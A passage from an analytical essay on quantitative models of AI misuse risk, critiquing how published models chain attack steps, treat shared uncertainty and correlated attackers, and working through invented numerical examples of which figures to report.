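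Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts a year, so in their model the number of attempts can't vary with the chance of success. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, acknowledge that they don't measure how the number of attackers varies with the chance of success, although they expect more people to try when success is more likely.

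### How the models link the steps of an attack

Two of the models break an attack into steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies that method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. For each kind, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success to get the expected yearly damage in dollars.

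To get the chance of success, they divide each attack into as many as 14 steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods. They ask experts how likely each step is to succeed given that the previous one has, and multiply the answers. The product is the correct probability if success at one step implies success at every earlier step.

The method doesn't assume that steps are independent, but it relies on experts correctly estimating each step's chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. As with Mueller's 20 barriers, these estimates should rise for later steps, because mostly skilled attackers get that far. An expert who gave every step the same chance as the first would underestimate the overall chance of success.

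Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose common danger thresholds for AI companies and multiply attempts, success and harm in a similar way. For biological attacks, they estimate each step separately for attackers of different skill, so the estimates can reflect that people who pass one step are more likely to pass the next. For cyberattacks, they don't separate the steps by type of attacker, and they say they neglect correlation between steps. They acknowledge that experts disagree about whether the biological estimates capture all the dependence.

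Both models also allow for alternative routes through a step, any one of which is enough. This uses the same one-minus-product calculation, applied to routes instead of users, and again assumes independence. Three routes with a 10% chance each give a 27% chance of success if they are independent, but only 10% if the same people would succeed on all three. Treating routes as independent can therefore overestimate the chance of success, although Anterola and colleagues point out that counting only one route underestimates it.

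### Uncertainty that applies to every attacker

An expert who overestimates the number of attackers may also overestimate their chance of success. Murray and colleagues preserve this link in their simulation by taking all the estimates in each run from a single expert.

Suppose one expert expects 10 attackers a year with a 1% chance of success each, and another expects 1,000 with a 10% chance. If the two are equally credible, the expected number of successes is 50 a year and the chance of at least one is 55%. Treating the number of attackers and the success rate as independent means averaging over all four combinations of the experts' estimates. This gives an expected 28 successes, which is too low, and a 68% chance of at least one, which is too high.

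Anterola and colleagues use single values throughout their cyber model and leave uncertainty ranges for later work. Those ranges can be wide. In their own evidence, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step network attack in two of ten trials, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. Whatever the true rate is, it applies to everyone who uses that model for a similar attack.

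The estimates by Murray and colleagues are more uncertain than their detail suggests. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI raises the risk in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts. In the ransomware scenario, which both assessed, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the model's. The average of the human estimates was higher than three quarters of the simulated results, so a small chance of very large losses accounts for much of the expected damage.

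The inputs also went out of date quickly. Murray and colleagues based their "state of the art" case partly on a model that solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues put the best score at about 93%. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions in any case.

#### Confidence in an average

Murray and colleagues want their methodology to support claims such as "we are 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion." That is different from a 90% chance that actual damage will exceed $1 billion. Suppose we know that an attack has exactly a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $200 billion. We can be certain that expected damage is $2 billion a year, but 99% of years would have no damage.

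Their simulation varies only the inputs, such as the success rate, and doesn't simulate how many attacks succeed in a particular year. They mention a two-level simulation as a possible extension. The outer level would draw a set of inputs, and the inner level would draw the number of successes in one year given those inputs.

### Do the models link attackers?

None of the three expected-harm models calculates how one attacker's success changes the chances of another's. Murray and colleagues include one shared factor, AI capability, which can raise both the number of attackers and their success rate. But for a given level of capability, they don't model whether attacks come in batches or whether one success leads to another.

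In the model by Anterola and colleagues, public access to an AI as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview adds about $68 billion a year to expected cybercrime damage. The inputs are illustrative values they chose themselves. About $50 billion of the added damage comes from the two least sophisticated of their five types of attacker, mostly through common crimes such as phishing. The same total could come from a million frauds at $68,000 each or from a 6.8% yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and these call for very different precautions.

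Anterola and colleagues compare their total with the $1 billion in damage that California's AI safety law, SB-53, uses in its definition of a catastrophic risk. They note that the law refers to a single incident, while their total covers a whole year. To decide whether one incident is likely to cause more than $1 billion in damage, an analyst would need to know how the total is distributed among incidents.

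They also add up the losses from ten kinds of attack as if the attacks were separate, although stolen passwords often lead to ransomware. The sum is still correct if each loss is counted only once, but the model would leave out the ransomware losses avoided by preventing password theft.

Under the central assumptions, restricting access would have to cut the added harm to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep it below $1 billion a year. Admitting 1.5% of users would achieve this only if they were, on average, no more dangerous than users as a whole. Vetting should exclude many dangerous people, but those planning an attack also have the most reason to get around it.

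| Model | Main result | Steps of an attack | Shared uncertainty | Links between attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Chance of a harmful answer | None | None | None; answers are independent |
| Clymer and colleagues | Expected harm above baseline | One success rate that rises with time spent | A test case in which all safeguards fail | None; attempts are independent |
| Murray and colleagues | Expected damage in each scenario | Each depends on the one before | All estimates in a run come from one expert | None beyond the level of AI |
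| Anterola and colleagues | Expected harm above baseline | Each depends on earlier ones, with some correlation left out | None; single values | None |

### Reworking the running example

The running example shows how to add the missing links. The corrections below use invented values.

**Start with independent users.** The expected count is one success a year, and the chance of at least one is 63%.

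The calculation could allow for **repeated successes by the same actor**. If each successful actor succeeds four times, an average of one success a year requires an average of 0.25 successful actors a year, and the chance of at least one such actor in a year is 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%.

The calculation can also allow for doubt about whether the route to harm is open. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it is open to anyone this year and a 90% chance that it is closed to everyone. For the overall average to stay at one success a year, the average must be ten if the route is open. If each successful actor succeeds four times, that means an average of 2.5 successful actors. The chance of at least one is then 1 − e^(−2.5), or 92%, if the route is open and zero if it is closed, so the overall chance is 10% of 92%, or about 9%.

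The table also includes the chance of ten or more successes, and the expected harm if the first success causes 100 units of harm and each further one causes 20.

| Calculation | Expected successes | At least one | Ten or more | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent users | 1 | 63% | 0.00001% | 71 |
| Four successes per successful actor | 1 | 22% | 0.2% | 38 |
| The same, with a 10% chance that the route is open | 1 | 9% | 4.6% | 27 |

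The corrections don't change the expected number of successes, but they make the chance of at least one about seven times lower and the chance of ten or more about 400,000 times higher.

It would be misleading to credit most of the fall in the at-least-one probability to the first correction, because whichever correction we apply second has less probability left to remove. If we apply the doubt about the route first, the probability falls from 63% to 10%, and accounting for repeated successes then lowers it only to 9%. The final probability is the same in either order.

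The same method works with more than two possibilities. An analyst lists the conditions that would change everyone's chances, such as a leaked jailbreak or a much stronger model, and gives each a probability. If μ is the expected number of successful actors under one condition, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−μ). The overall risk is the average of these chances, weighted by the probability of each condition. This assumes that actors are independent under each condition. If they also copy one another, the calculation for each condition has to include that.

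### Which inputs matter most?

The answer depends on which result the reader cares about. The next table starts from the final row of the previous table and changes one input at a time. The average p stays the same when the chance that the route is open changes.

| Change | Expected successes | At least one | Ten or more | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 9.2% | 4.6% | 27 |
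| Average p ten times higher | 10 | 10% | 10% | 208 |
| Average p ten times lower | 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.02% | 4 |
| One success per successful actor | 1 | 10% | 5.4% | 28 |
| Twenty successes per successful actor | 1 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 23 |
| 50% chance that the route is open | 1 | 20% | 0.7% | 36 |
| 1% chance that the route is open | 1 | 1% | 1% | 21 |

The average p has by far the largest effect on the expected count and expected harm. But raising it tenfold barely changes the at-least-one probability, which is already close to its 10% ceiling. To estimate that probability more accurately, the analyst should study whether the route is open, since more precise data on individual users would add little.

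The priorities change when successes are much rarer. If one success were expected every 1,000 years and each successful actor succeeded four times, the yearly chance of at least one success would be about 0.025%, whether the route had a 10% or a 100% chance of being open. Only the average p and the number of successes per actor would matter. For a mass-casualty attack, only the average p would matter, because one person is unlikely to succeed twice.

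Over longer periods, total risk also depends on how long the shared condition lasts. If the route has a 10% chance of being permanently open and is otherwise permanently closed, the chance of at least one success in ten years is still only 10%. If it instead has an independent 10% chance of being open each year, the ten-year figure is 62%. Both cases give the same one-year forecast.

### Avoiding a double discount

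The route correction keeps the average p fixed because p in the running example is the chance of completing the harm, which already accounts for every obstacle, including any offline bottleneck. A 10% chance that the bottleneck is open changes how successes are spread across possible years, but it doesn't reduce their average number.

An analyst who multiplied p by 10% again would count the same obstacle twice. This would lower the expected number of events from 1 to 0.1 and the probability of at least one event from 9.2% to 2.2%.

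The extra factor is correct if p applies only when the route is open. Suppose researchers estimated the one-in-100-million chance by assuming that attackers could get everything they needed. The average p is then one in a billion, and 2.2% is the right answer. So the analyst needs to know what the researchers assumed when they estimated p.

Murray and colleagues take care to avoid a similar mistake between steps. If their estimates for other steps already reflect how well attackers avoid detection, they give the detection-avoidance step a 100% chance of success or leave it out. Similarly, if p is already based on the number of successful people, it doesn't need to be divided by four to account for repeated successes.

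### Which figures to report together

A single number can hide most of what the calculation shows. An analyst should report at least four:

- **The expected count**, which doesn't depend on how users are linked.
- **The at-least-one probability**, which matters most when a single success would be a disaster.
- **The chance of many successes**, with "many" set at the number that would overwhelm defenders.
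- **Expected harm above baseline**, which shows how much AI adds.

The last figure requires a second calculation for a world without AI. Suppose successes would then average 0.1 a year instead of one, with the same clustering and the same doubt about the route. The second table already shows that case in the row where p is ten times lower.

| | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
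| Expected successes a year | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| At least one | 9.2% | 2.2% | 7 points |
| Ten or more | 4.6% | 0.02% | 4.5 points |
| Expected harm | 27 | 4 | 24 units |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.)

The analyst should state the period, what counts as a success, and the chance that the route is open. The last of these is often the least certain, so it helps to give results for several values. A reader who is sure the route is open can then see that the chance of at least one success is 22%, and that they disagree with the analyst about the route rather than the arithmetic.

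The two-level simulation that Murray and colleagues describe could produce all four figures at once. Each run would first draw the shared conditions and uncertain inputs, then the successful actors, and then the number of successes and the harm for each. The fraction of runs with at least one success and the fraction with ten or more would estimate the two probabilities. Averaging over all runs would estimate the expected count and expected harm.
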